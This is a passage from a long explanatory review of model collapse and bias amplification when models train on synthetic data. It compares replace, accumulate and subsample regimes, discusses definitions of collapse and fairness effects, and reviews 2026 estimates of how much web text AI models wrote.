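Kazdan and colleagues also tested their "subsample" scenario, which keeps the amount of training data fixed, in five settings: bell curves, kernel density estimation, linear regression, fine-tuned Gemma models and language models pretrained on TinyStories. The first three ran for 100 generations, with 10 to 1,000 samples in each. In all five, the error was between those for "replace" and "accumulate", and it usually leveled off. They describe the decline in performance as slow and gradual rather than explosive.

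The height example suggests why it levels off. If each estimate uses 100 heights drawn at random from the whole pool, its expected squared error approaches a little under three times that of the first estimate, compared with 1.645 times under "accumulate". The random draw adds error to every estimate, but each new batch changes the growing pool less than the one before.

The same reasoning applies to a word that occurred once in the original text, if each model learns its training set perfectly. Under "accumulate", the word can never leave the data and its expected share stays the same, but its actual share can fall a long way by chance. The probability that the first nine synthetic batches all lack the word, leaving it with a tenth of its original share, is about 6 percent. Under "subsample", the tenth model's draw would miss the word more than a third of the time. That model would then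 have no evidence that the word exists, but a later model could draw it again. Under "replace", a word missing from one model's training set would be lost permanently.

Kazdan and colleagues, who think the danger is overstated, also tested whether the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training set. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on many mixtures of real and synthetic responses, and found that both the number and the share had an effect. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a small amount of synthetic data reduced the error, and the best amount to add was around 1,024 synthetic examples. With more real data than that, adding unfiltered synthetic data almost always did harm. In some cases, removing all the synthetic examples helped more than doubling the number of real ones.

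### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differing definitions of model collapse. They found eight definitions in 28 papers and grouped them by what they concern: error on real data, changes in the shape of the distribution, or how much a model gains from additional data. They then applied all eight to the linear regression that Gerstgrasser's team had analyzed.

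| What counts as collapse | Under "replace" | Under "accumulate" |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in population risk | Yes | No |
| Any rise in population risk | Yes | Yes |
| Population risk that grows without limit | Yes | No |
| Variance that shrinks to zero | No | No |
| A change in the scaling law | Yes | Yes |
| Peaks of the real distribution vanishing or blurring together | No | No |
| Disappearance of the real tail | No | No |
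| Appearance of invented data unlike anything real | No | No |

Whether a model has collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. Alemohammad and colleagues trained successive face generators on a growing pool of images and measured error by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. The distance doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any increase in error as collapse, so they concluded that real data had only delayed an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulating images had prevented collapse, because the error had stopped growing. Both teams read the curve correctly, but a user of that generator would still get images twice as far from real ones by this measure.

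Shumailov and colleagues' theorem about bell curves mixes two definitions of model collapse: the fitted variance shrinks to zero, and the average squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the variance shrinks. Each generation adds σ²/n to the mean's expected squared error, where n is the number of samples, and these additions never stop. The variance also contributes to the distance, but its contribution stays bounded. (Schaeffer's team give the limit of this contribution as zero, but in a run where the fitted variance has vanished it equals the original variance, which doesn't affect their argument.)

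This endless growth is again a feature of the average across runs. Ott proved that in almost every run the mean settles while the variance goes to zero, even if the sample size grows in proportion to the generation number. In a typical run, then, the error levels off and all the variety disappears. A limit on the error therefore doesn't guarantee that variety survives, which has to be proved separately.

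Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar objection about the language model in Shumailov's 2023 preprint. Its perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. They argue that this isn't collapse if collapse means growing error or a vanishing tail, and that it counts as collapse only because later models began to produce text that the first model would never have generated. They are right about the error, but perplexity is an average over all the test text, so a plateau doesn't show that the tail survived.

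### Which conditions are realistic

Schaeffer and colleagues propose giving more weight to studies that resemble the way leading developers pretrain their models. They list five conditions:

- Computing power for pretraining is increasing. Meta used about 2,000 processors for its first Llama model, 4,000 for the second and 16,000 for the third.
- Training sets are growing. The same three models learned from 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens.
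- Data quality is improving, because developers filter better and newer models write better text.
- Synthetic data accumulate alongside real data.
- The share of real data is falling, although it may never reach zero.

Studies in which all the old data is deleted fail the fourth condition, so Schaeffer's team discount the most alarming results. They apply the same standard to reassuring results. Bertrand and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* that models remain stable if the first one is good enough and the share of real data stays high enough. In their analysis, each model starts from its predecessor's weights, and Schaeffer's team know of no leading model trained that way.

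They also warn against concluding that stability requires a steady share of real data. Such a share is sufficient, but the work on accumulation shows that it isn't always necessary. According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), researchers believe that even a single data point from the outside world could be enough to prevent collapse.

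Zhu and colleagues give another reassuring proof, for a method that edits real text instead of generating new text. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the proof works only if the number of edits drops by a fixed proportion in every generation. When Zhu's team trained GPT-2, the share of edited text declined only slightly.

The listed conditions describe a period of growth, and not all of that growth can continue indefinitely. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect the supply of training data to run out eventually, and cite an estimate of about a quadrillion available tokens. The third condition also relies on quality for the average reader and coverage of rare material improving together, which the list doesn't establish.

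### How long total collapse would take

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that even under "replace", collapse could be too slow to matter. They return to the case of a perfect learner that redraws its training set in every generation until only one item is left. Citing a standard result on Wright–Fisher drift, they give the expected number of generations as proportional to

D × H,

where D is the number of items in each training set and H is the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of how evenly it is spread over different items. For N equally common items, H is log N. Since D could be around a quadrillion and text has high entropy, they conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

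The formula is correct for two items, where the expected time is about 2D × H, but not for many. Tracing the copies backward in time shows why. Any two items in a training set have a 1/D chance of being copies of the same item in the previous set. With k separate lines of descent, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so two of the lines merge after about 2D/(k(k − 1)) generations on average. These waits, from D lines down to one, add up to about 2D generations. By then every item descends from a single original, so all the items are identical.

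Total collapse therefore takes at most about 2D generations on average. It takes close to that long when the data starts with many different items and none of them dominates, and less time when there are only a few. For a million equally common items, D × log N would give almost 14D, which is about seven times too long. The correction makes no practical difference, because neither 2 quadrillion nor 14 quadrillion generations could be reached.

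A more serious problem is that timing total collapse misses the earlier loss of rare items. An item that occurred once in the original text has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first generation, whether the training set holds a thousand items or a quadrillion. Anyone who looked for such items would see the onset of collapse immediately. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that readers might also want to know how quickly tail information disappears, and they simulated how entropy declines before total collapse. But entropy summarizes the whole distribution and can remain high while many rare items disappear.

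### What remains in dispute

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. But they expect models to lose some peaks of the real distribution and part of its tail, where rare content lies. They don't know how much will be lost or how fast, and they note that the harm often falls on subgroups of people. They think scaling laws may also change, in ways that nobody has yet worked out. As far as they knew in 2025, researchers had not established how forms of collapse other than rising average error depend on whether old data are kept. The strongest results for this view therefore concern average error, and its defenders accept that models may lose the rare content that matters most to people with unusual questions.

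Schaeffer and colleagues also list objections to their own position, which they call valid and don't try to refute. Their five conditions may be wrong, overemphasized or liable to change, and don't cover settings other than pretraining, such as fine-tuning on a small dataset. Other researchers may dispute the eight definitions or how the team assigned them to papers. A cautious reader could also argue that preparing for a collapse that never comes would do less harm than letting poor synthetic text flood the web and block later progress.

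The main counterargument comes from *Strong Model Collapse*, which appeared before the position paper and found that even a small constant share of flawed synthetic data limits how much a model can improve with more data. Dohmatob and colleagues accept that more elaborate ways of mixing the data in each generation can help, but these require real data to grow at least as fast as synthetic data. Schaeffer's team reply that error stays bounded when data accumulates, even as the real share approaches zero.

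Both claims can be true because they are based on different comparisons. In the regression example, the hundredth model under "accumulate" has 1.63 times the error of the first, a small and limited increase. But it has learned from 100 times as much data. If all of that data had been real, its error would have been about 0.01 times that of the first model, or roughly 160 times lower than it is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare the model with its ancestor and find no collapse, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data still improves the model and find that it does not. The second comparison matters most where synthetic text replaces real text that developers could have collected. If no more real text exists, they could not have achieved the 160-fold improvement.

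## The view that minority groups are harmed while averages hold

Even when a model's average error is limited, some groups can bear more of the error than others. Some researchers argue that bias amplification increases the share borne by particular groups. Unlike the loss of rare content, bias amplification can harm groups that aren't rare, such as one that makes up 40 percent of the data. It also needs a cause other than chance, because resampling alone favors no group. A bias keeps growing only if something pushes the data in the same direction in every generation.

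### How a small push adds up

Suppose 60 percent of a large set of biographies use "he" and 40 percent use "she", and a model learns this split exactly. At a temperature of 1, the biographies it generates would show the same split, apart from random variation. With a million biographies per generation, this variation would typically move the share by about 0.05 percentage points in one generation and 0.15 points in ten.

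At a temperature of 0.8, the software raises each probability to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The odds of "he" against "she" rise from 1.5 to 1.5^1.25, or about 1.66, which is a share of 62 percent. If the next model learns that split exactly and the software uses the same temperature, the odds after n generations are

1.5^(1.25^n).

The share of "he" reaches 78 percent after five generations and 98 percent after ten. No model in the series has learned anything wrongly, and the share in each model's output is within 5 percentage points of the share in its training data.

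How fast the share grows, and whether it stops growing, depends on what else is in each training set. The table shows the share of "he" in each model's output.

| Training set | Model 1 | Model 5 | Model 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 62% | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| All earlier data plus the latest batch | 62% | 67% | 69% | 100%, but very slowly |
| Half new human data every time | 62% | 66% | 66% | 66% |

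In the last row, the training data settle near 63 percent, halfway between the human biographies at 60 percent and the model's at 66 percent. New human data keep bringing the share back down, while a fixed stock of old data only slows its growth.

Low temperature is one of several things that can shift the shares of different labels. Always choosing the most likely label, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, turns a 60 percent share into 100 percent in a single generation. Selection can be more gradual. If people repost "he" biographies 10 percent more often than "she" biographies, the odds of "he" grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and a 60 percent share reaches 80 percent after ten generations. Selection can favor either option, including the less common one, whereas low temperature favors whichever is already ahead and leaves an even split unchanged.

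Synthetic data can also be less accurate for a group without strengthening a stereotype about it. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, study whether tables of synthetic personal records lose more of their usefulness for some groups than for others. One cause is sample size. If a group supplies 1,000 of 100,000 records, chance errors in its averages will be about ten times as large as for everyone else, other things being equal. A group's data may also follow more complicated patterns than the model can represent, and the random noise that developers add to protect privacy can obscure a small group's data more easily. Andrey and colleagues propose training a separate model for each group, which helps with complicated patterns but leaves each model with less data.

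### A limit on the growth

Taori and Hashimoto worked out how far a push can go when people keep adding data of their own. In each round, m new examples have labels from people and k have labels from the latest model, and developers retrain on everything gathered so far. Let δ be the largest average gap that can open between the bias of a model's labels and the bias of its training data. Then the model's bias never differs from that of the original human labels by more than

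(m + k)/m × δ.

This follows from a short calculation. Suppose the training data have drifted from the human labels by an amount b, and each new batch contains m human labels and k model labels. The new model labels are off by at most b + δ, and the new human labels have no bias. In the worst case, the drift stops when a new batch has the same average bias as the data already collected, so b = k(b + δ)/(m + k), which gives b = kδ/m. The model's own labels are off by a further δ, so their bias is at most 2δ if people label half of the new examples and 5δ if they label a fifth. If people label none, the bias has no limit.

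In the biography example, δ is about 5 points, the most that a temperature of 0.8 can add to any share. With half human data, the bound is therefore 10 points, and the actual increase is 6. In practice, Taori and Hashimoto estimate δ from the first model alone, and they acknowledge that this estimate can be too low. Here the first model adds only 2.4 points, which would give a bound of 4.8 points, less than the actual increase.

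The bound also assumes that the model doesn't change what kinds of photographs or prompts people supply, and that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does. The bound is most useful when δ is small, which is the case when a model's outputs behave like random samples from its training data. A model that has learned the right probabilities and samples from them behaves this way by design. Some classifiers that always choose the most likely label also behave this way, provided they fit their training examples almost perfectly. A simple lookup that copies the label of the most similar training photograph would too, because it would reproduce the original mix of labels on photographs it can't tell apart.

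Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on three tasks. In the first, a classifier sorted small pictures into ten classes, and half of the pictures showed dogs. Its bias toward dogs grew very little over 90 rounds. The share of pictures it labeled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it labeled 80 percent of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labeled half. Accuracy rose by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold.

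The second task was to describe photographs of activities such as cooking, including the gender of the person shown. In the activities that Taori and Hashimoto tracked, women made up about 70 percent of the people in the original labels, but the first model labeled 90 percent of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 percent when most of the data was model-labeled and 95 percent when half was. In activities where men predominated, the share labeled as women fell below 10 percent. The bound was uninformative here, since a δ of 20 points allows the share to pass 100 percent. Most of the 27-point increase came before any feedback, since the first model, trained only on human labels, accounted for 20 points.

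For the third task, GPT-2 completed sentences from a collection chosen to include toxic text. Taori and Hashimoto compared top-p sampling with beam search. Over 13 rounds, the share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5 percent with top-p sampling and fell by about 3 percentage points with beam search. The human completions were toxic 23 percent of the time, so here, favoring likely text made the output less toxic than the data. It also made the text more repetitive. The average number of quotation marks per completion, a rough sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, beyond the estimated bound, and only from 0.4 to 0.6 with top-p sampling.

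They then trained the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it would fit its training examples closely and behave more like a sampler. The final number of quotation marks dropped to 0.8. But perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, and a quarter of the model's five-token sequences came straight from its training data, up from 11 percent. The result is a useful check on the theory, though few developers would accept these side effects.

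### Chains of classifiers and image generators

Taori and Hashimoto's models changed only the labels or the ends of sentences. Image generators can also change which people appear in the data. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) uses the term "model-induced distribution shift" for any change in the data that earlier models caused. The term covers model collapse, the passing on of labels, and the change that occurs when people stop using a system that serves them badly, so that later datasets contain fewer people like them.

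Wyllie and colleagues built two kinds of chain. In the classifier chain, a generator trained once on real images supplies all the images, and each new classifier learns from its predecessor's labels. In the other chain, each new generator also learns from the previous generator's images, so both the images and the labels can drift. They ran the chains for 40 generations on two sets of colored digits, where color represented group membership, and for five to ten generations on two collections of faces, CelebA and FairFace.

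When only the labels drifted, accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15 percent and the differences between groups grew. On one of the two sets, the gap in error rates between groups rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On FairFace, where the task was to identify gender, accuracy fell from 57 percent to the level of guessing within ten generations.

The best-known result comes from CelebA, where classifiers predicted whether people had rated a face as attractive. When both the generators and the classifiers learned from their predecessors, accuracy dropped by 15 percent and the minority gender group disappeared completely from the generated images. This is weak evidence that good averages can hide harm, because overall accuracy was poor too. The classifiers were never much above 60 percent accurate on a yes-or-no question and ended up at chance level, which anyone testing them on real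 photographs would have noticed.

When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier in the label-only chain against its predecessor's labels, accuracy came out near 100 percent and the groups appeared to receive almost equal treatment. An evaluator who checked the classifiers against the newest data would therefore have missed the unequal treatment. A developer who scrapes a test set from the web without knowing that a model labeled it is in the same position.

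A comparison on the digits better supports the view that averages can mislead. Some classifiers learned from labels given by their predecessors, while others always learned from labels given by a classifier trained on the original data. As the generated images deteriorated, the first kind adapted and ended up 10 to 20 points more accurate. But they treated the two groups much less equally, by as much as 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 for one set of digits, so a developer choosing by average accuracy would have picked the less fair models.

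The direction of the drift was hard to predict. One set of digits turned into shapes resembling an 8 and the other into shapes resembling a 3. Wyllie and colleagues defined the favorable label as the one the models collapsed toward and gave it more often to the majority group, so the digit experiments can't show that collapse naturally favors a majority. In CelebA, the surviving faces came from the majority group but received the unfavorable label. The FairFace classifiers' outputs became mostly older white men, although younger white men were the largest group in the data.

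To counteract the drift, Wyllie and colleagues designed STAR, a sampling method that favors the smaller group. It is based on "algorithmic reparation", the idea of using models to redress past discrimination. For each training batch, STAR draws more candidates than it needs, usually a quarter more. Classifiers estimate each candidate's label and group, and STAR fills an equal quota for every combination of label and group. It fills any remaining places at random, mostly with majority examples.

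In the classifier chain, STAR reduced unfairness on both sets of digits and on CelebA. It did not help on FairFace, because the generator had produced too few usable faces of most races to fill the quotas. When applied to the generators instead, STAR preserved the balance of groups better on all four datasets, but it reduced accuracy on CelebA and one set of digits. An inherent risk of the method is that it reuses minority examples more often, which exposes them to more rounds of mislabeling and deterioration. Using real data for half of each training set improved accuracy and fairness considerably, and STAR then helped much less.

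Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, found that generated data don't always make a bias grow. They trained several kinds of classifier on sets that kept all the original images and added filtered images from recent generators. On colored digits, accuracy rose over ten generations for most classifiers and the average gaps between colors narrowed slightly. Starting with an uneven mix of colors didn't make the bias grow noticeably faster. Accuracy for the worst-performing groups was less stable, rising for some classifiers and falling for others.

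On everyday objects, the simplest network lost up to 20 percent of its accuracy, but the gaps between subgroups shrank for every classifier trained from scratch. The smaller gaps may not have benefited anyone, because a gap can shrink when the better-served group loses more accuracy. On a third dataset, the classifiers came to rely less on misleading backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that whether bias grows or shrinks depends on the dataset, the classifier and the generator. They conjecture a formula for this but did not measure its constants. Their subgroups were colors and types of object, not people. Still, the contrast with Wyllie's all-synthetic chains fits the biography example, in which real data limit a shift that would otherwise continue.

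### Political lean in generated news

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, looked for the same effect in text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American political news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote every article by continuing its title and each of its 64-token blocks. The next model trained only on these rewritten articles, and so on for ten generations. A separate classifier, trained on other articles to recognize the outlets' leanings, labeled the results.

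Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2 already leaned right: 47 percent of its articles were right-leaning and only about 5 percent were left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 54 percent, and it peaked at 68 percent in the sixth generation. The centrist share stayed at around 35 percent, so almost all of this growth displaced left-leaning articles. In one article about Donald Trump's immigration policy, the first model changed "undocumented immigrant" to "illegal immigrants", and later versions kept the change.

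A balanced training set didn't prevent the lean, because it came from the model's earlier training and from the way the model generated text. Wang and colleagues generated the text without random sampling, which is close to a temperature of zero, and didn't test whether the lean would have grown under ordinary sampling. By the tenth generation the text was also largely incoherent, and a classifier trained on real journalism may not label such text reliably. Perplexity kept falling because repetitive text is easy to predict.

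Keeping a random 10 percent of the real articles in every training set prevented the decline in quality and brought the right-leaning share down to 42 percent by the tenth generation. Accumulating all earlier data did about as well. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues concluded from such results that both methods work against bias as well as collapse. They later qualified this after an experiment with only centrist articles, in which the text stayed readable with 10 percent real data but the centrist share of the output rose from 73 to 88 percent. They take this as evidence that bias can grow without collapse.

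That reading depends on what counts as bias. Every real article in the second experiment came from a centrist outlet, so a model that copied its human data perfectly would have produced 100 percent centrist articles. The rise from 73 to 88 percent moved the model closer to the human data, but its output was still less lopsided than the data, so it didn't amplify their bias. The result still shows that retaining human data preserves whatever slant the data have.

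Wang and colleagues also argue that the two problems have separate causes inside the model. Of 9,216 artificial neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed in step with the political lean and 1,033 had weights that did so with text quality. The two sets shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 or so expected by chance if the sets were unrelated. The analysis is correlational, and at the 5 percent threshold they used, about 460 neurons would be flagged for each problem by chance alone.

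### Whether unfairness comes first

If bias grew before other damage became visible, developers could make a model less fair without their usual tests showing a problem. Proskurina and colleagues claimed in August 2026 to have found this pattern, which they call "fairness collapse". They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies labeled by gender and profession. They took equal numbers from each of 28 professions to keep common ones from dominating. They then trained the model for five rounds on biographies it had generated.

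In the "recursive" runs, each round continued from the previous model's weights, while in the "iterative" runs, each round restarted from the same earlier model and only the synthetic text passed from one round to the next. The runs also differed in how the model wrote the biographies. In "seeded" generation, which used a temperature of 0.9, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so nearly half of the average training text was still human-written. In "few-shot" generation, it wrote a new biography from three real examples in the same profession.

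To measure fairness, Proskurina and colleagues gave the model real biographies that it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the person's true profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they calculated how much more often the model was right about men than about women. The equal-opportunity gap combines these differences across all 28 professions, giving extra weight to larger differences. They tracked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, on which guessing scores 25 percent.

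In the seeded recursive run, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 points over five rounds and widened in 20 of the 28 professions. The model recognized male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses at the start and 43 points less often by the end. The difference between female and male attorneys, who were recognized more often, grew from 21 to 49 points. The gender score on SoFA, a test of how unevenly a model assigns probability to stereotypes about different groups, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020. Perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55.

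Proskurina and colleagues measured perplexity on each round's own training data, which from the first synthetic round on was partly text the model had generated. The improvement in perplexity is therefore not evidence that the model was otherwise working well.

MMLU is a better test of the claim, and the model's score on it fell from 42 to 32 percent in the same run. Working out how much of this the synthetic text caused requires the control in the paper's appendix, where the model kept training on the human biographies. The table gives the equal-opportunity gap, then the MMLU score in percent.

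| Rounds after the first human training | Human text only | Seeded, recursive | Few-shot, recursive | Seeded, iterative | Few-shot, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 / 42 | 13.18 / 42 | 13.18 / 42 | 13.18 / 42 | 13.18 / 42 |
| 1 | 12.57 / 40 | 15.84 / 42 | 16.36 / 41 | 17.51 / 42 | 16.39 / 41 |
| 2 | 11.31 / 38 | 15.37 / 40 | 18.82 / 39 | 17.40 / 40 | 16.44 / 41 |
| 3 | 12.44 / 36 | 15.90 / 36 | 15.64 / 29 | 14.15 / 40 | 18.15 / 40 |
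| 4 | 12.57 / 35 | 20.37 / 34 | 13.93 / 27 | 18.34 / 39 | 19.66 / 39 |
| 5 | not reported | 19.38 / 32 | 13.45 / 25 | 17.92 / 39 | 18.90 / 37 |

After four rounds, the MMLU score was almost as low with human text as in the seeded recursive run. Repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, whether people or a model wrote them, therefore explains most of that decline, so the decline is weak evidence of when model collapse began. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 points in the human-text control but rose in every synthetic run, which strengthens the case that synthetic text made the model less fair.

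The evidence for the timing claim is strongest in the first round, when the gap grew by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four synthetic runs while MMLU scores changed by less than 2 points. The few-shot iterative run is the clearest case of harm hidden by a good average. By the fourth round, the model's accuracy in choosing the right profession had risen from 80 to 83 percent, but the gap had grown by half.

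The few-shot recursive run fits the claim less well. Its gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round, then fell to 13.45, close to its starting point, as its MMLU score dropped to the level of guessing. Its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80 to 72 percent, so the model was making more mistakes about everyone rather than becoming fair again. A small gap can therefore mean either equal treatment or general failure, so it is a poor warning sign unless developers also track accuracy.

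Other measures give mixed support. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matched alternative. In the seeded recursive run, that rate rose from 58 percent to 61 percent in the first round and ended at 56 percent, with no steady trend. Proskurina and colleagues also cite a growing gap between how well the model predicts men's and women's biographies, but the gap grew almost as much in the human-only control. The control has no SoFA scores, so it is unclear how much of the doubling in the SoFA score came from synthetic text. The first round of training on human text had already raised the score from 0.425 to 0.509.

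The size of the gap is also uncertain. The paper gives one value per round, without margins of error, and results for some professions vary widely between rounds. Among people who work as models, the seeded recursive run was 21 points worse at recognizing men in the fourth round and 24 points worse at recognizing women in the fifth. Attorneys, nurses and pastors account for more than half of the final score, because squaring the differences gives the largest ones extra weight. Proskurina and colleagues caution that they studied only gender, in English biographies, with a small model.

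The runs also don't establish what caused the push. A temperature of 0.9 would strengthen existing associations, as in the example of "he" and "she", but the researchers did not repeat the training at a temperature of 1 to see whether the gap still grew. In the seeded iterative run, nearly all of the increase came in the first round and later rounds added no clear trend, much as Taori and Hashimoto's first model accounted for most of the distortion in the activity photographs. If that pattern holds for larger models, a developer could make a system less fair by training it just once on another model's text, as in distillation.

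## How much training data now comes from models

How far these effects reach deployed systems depends on the share of their training data that models wrote. The leading developers don't publish that figure, but researchers can estimate how much of the public web was written or edited by models. Four teams did so in 2026, and their estimates ranged from 10 to 35 percent.

### Four measurements of the web

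Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new websites. They sampled English pages that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025 and took the longest paragraph of each, discarding those with fewer than 100 words. Pangram v3, a commercial detector, classified almost none of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted before ChatGPT's release and about 35 percent by mid-2025. In the team's earlier comparison of four detectors, Pangram made no mistakes on test texts of more than 50 words.

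The other three teams used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text in language models' training sets. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. An open version of Pangram found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of the pages from July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35 percent. According to Pew's published methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and they aren't a random subset.

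*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites instead of individual pages. It scored 15 pages from each of 117,069 English sites with Binoculars, a free detector, and trained a simple classifier on the spread of each site's scores. Using many pages per site cancels out many of the detector's mistakes. On test sites of known origin, the method wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of human-written sites and missed about 1.5 percent of model-written ones. It labeled 7.3 percent of the whole sample as mostly model-written, and 20.9 percent of the sites first archived in early 2026.

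That last figure is probably too low. The share had already reached 25 percent for sites from the first half of 2025, and He and Govindan suspect that the measured share fell afterward because newer models write text that Binoculars classifies as human-written. Their method missed all 67 sites that they generated with the website builder Wix in September 2026, as well as every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

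In the largest of the four studies, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots. They estimate that models wrote or edited the text on about 24 percent of pages in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Visokay and colleagues were the only one of the four teams to correct their estimate for both kinds of detector error. If p is the true share of model-written pages, a detector flags a share of

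p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate,

where sensitivity is the proportion of model-written pages that it catches. They measured the false-positive rate on snapshots from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake, and the sensitivity on collections of text of known origin. The open Pangram detector wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and caught about 72 percent of fully model-written English texts. With those error rates, it would flag only about 27 percent of pages if the true share were 33 percent.

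| Study | What it counted | Detector | False positives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | None in tests on texts over 50 words | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram | About 1% of pages from before ChatGPT | 10% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 | Binoculars, 15 pages per site | 0.12% of sites | 20.9% |
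| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | 4.5% of English-only pages, corrected for | About 24% |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates vary partly because they cover pages of different ages. Most of the web is older than ChatGPT, so the share is much higher among new pages than among all pages, which is why Pew's researchers got both 10 and 35 percent from one snapshot. Their figure for dated pages matches Dolezal and colleagues', but the two results aren't fully independent because both rely on detectors from the same company.

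The teams also treated mixed authorship differently. He and Govindan tried to exclude sites where people had written the text and used a model to polish it, whereas the other three teams counted edited text. Detectors also differ in how often they flag mixed text. In a set of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, the open Pangram detector flagged 94 percent and Binoculars flagged 34 percent. Pangram's detectors also flagged a quarter or more of the documents in which a model had supplied less than a quarter of the words. A page that counts as AI text in these studies may therefore have been written mostly by a person.

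The largest disagreement is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33 percent of English-only pages contained model text in August 2026, more than three times Pew's figure for English pages a month earlier, although both teams used the open Pangram detector. Pew's researchers did not correct for missed text, but if their detector also caught 72 percent of it, the correction would raise their figure only to about 13 percent. Visokay's team also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removes about four in ten archived pages. Pew's cut-off may have been stricter, since it flagged fewer pages from before ChatGPT. Each of these differences would help explain the gap, but their sizes are unknown, so the true share of English pages could lie anywhere between the two figures.

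The narrow margin that Visokay and colleagues report, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, understates this uncertainty. Their fitted model implies that Binoculars did barely better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one detector and how much model text it misses. They could not measure that miss rate on the web itself, because nobody knows which pages models wrote. If the detector caught 90 percent of English model text instead of 72 percent, the same flags would imply a share of 26 percent instead of 33 percent.

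The estimate for pages with no English, 17 percent, is even less reliable. The detector caught only 36 percent of the model-written texts in a multilingual test set, so each correctly flagged page represents almost three model-written pages. The test texts came from models of around 2023 and did not include French, Spanish or Japanese.

All four studies also miss large parts of the internet. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind logins or on sites that block it, which excludes many social media platforms. Detectors are unreliable on short posts and comments.

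### Where the model text is and how it differs

Model text is spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on about 30 percent of .com pages but only 6 percent of .edu and .gov pages. They also ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. The share was 12 percent in the best-connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*, and 28 percent in the least connected group.

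The two least central groups accounted for 79 percent of the growth in model text since late 2021. They consist mainly of sites run by small businesses, local organizations and individuals, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. Such sites may be the only online source for some specialized or local knowledge. If so, model text is growing fastest where much of the web's rare content is. The study didn't measure where rare content is found, and new model-written pages can appear there without replacing human ones.

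Money appears to drive much of the growth. He and Govindan found that 80 percent of the mostly model-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 60 percent of the others. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web's content changed as model text spread. They measured how similar pairs of websites were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. The average was 0.070 for pairs of AI-generated or AI-assisted sites, 33 percent higher than the 0.053 for pairs of other sites, but two randomly chosen sites had little in common in either group. Months with more model text also had more similar sites overall, with a correlation of 0.47. That is evidence of narrowing, although anything else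 that changed steadily over the same three years could produce a similar correlation.

The study found no significant rise in the share of false claims as the amount of model text increased. GPT-4o-mini extracted factual claims from the sites, and 50 people checked them. Writing style did not become significantly more uniform either, but the test was crude and only compared which three-character sequences the texts shared. In a survey for the same study, 75 percent of US adults agreed that they were encountering more false information as AI content spread.

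These results suggest that scraped model text threatens variety more than average accuracy. They don't show that rare facts are safe, because the checkers checked only the claims the sites made.

### From the web to the training set

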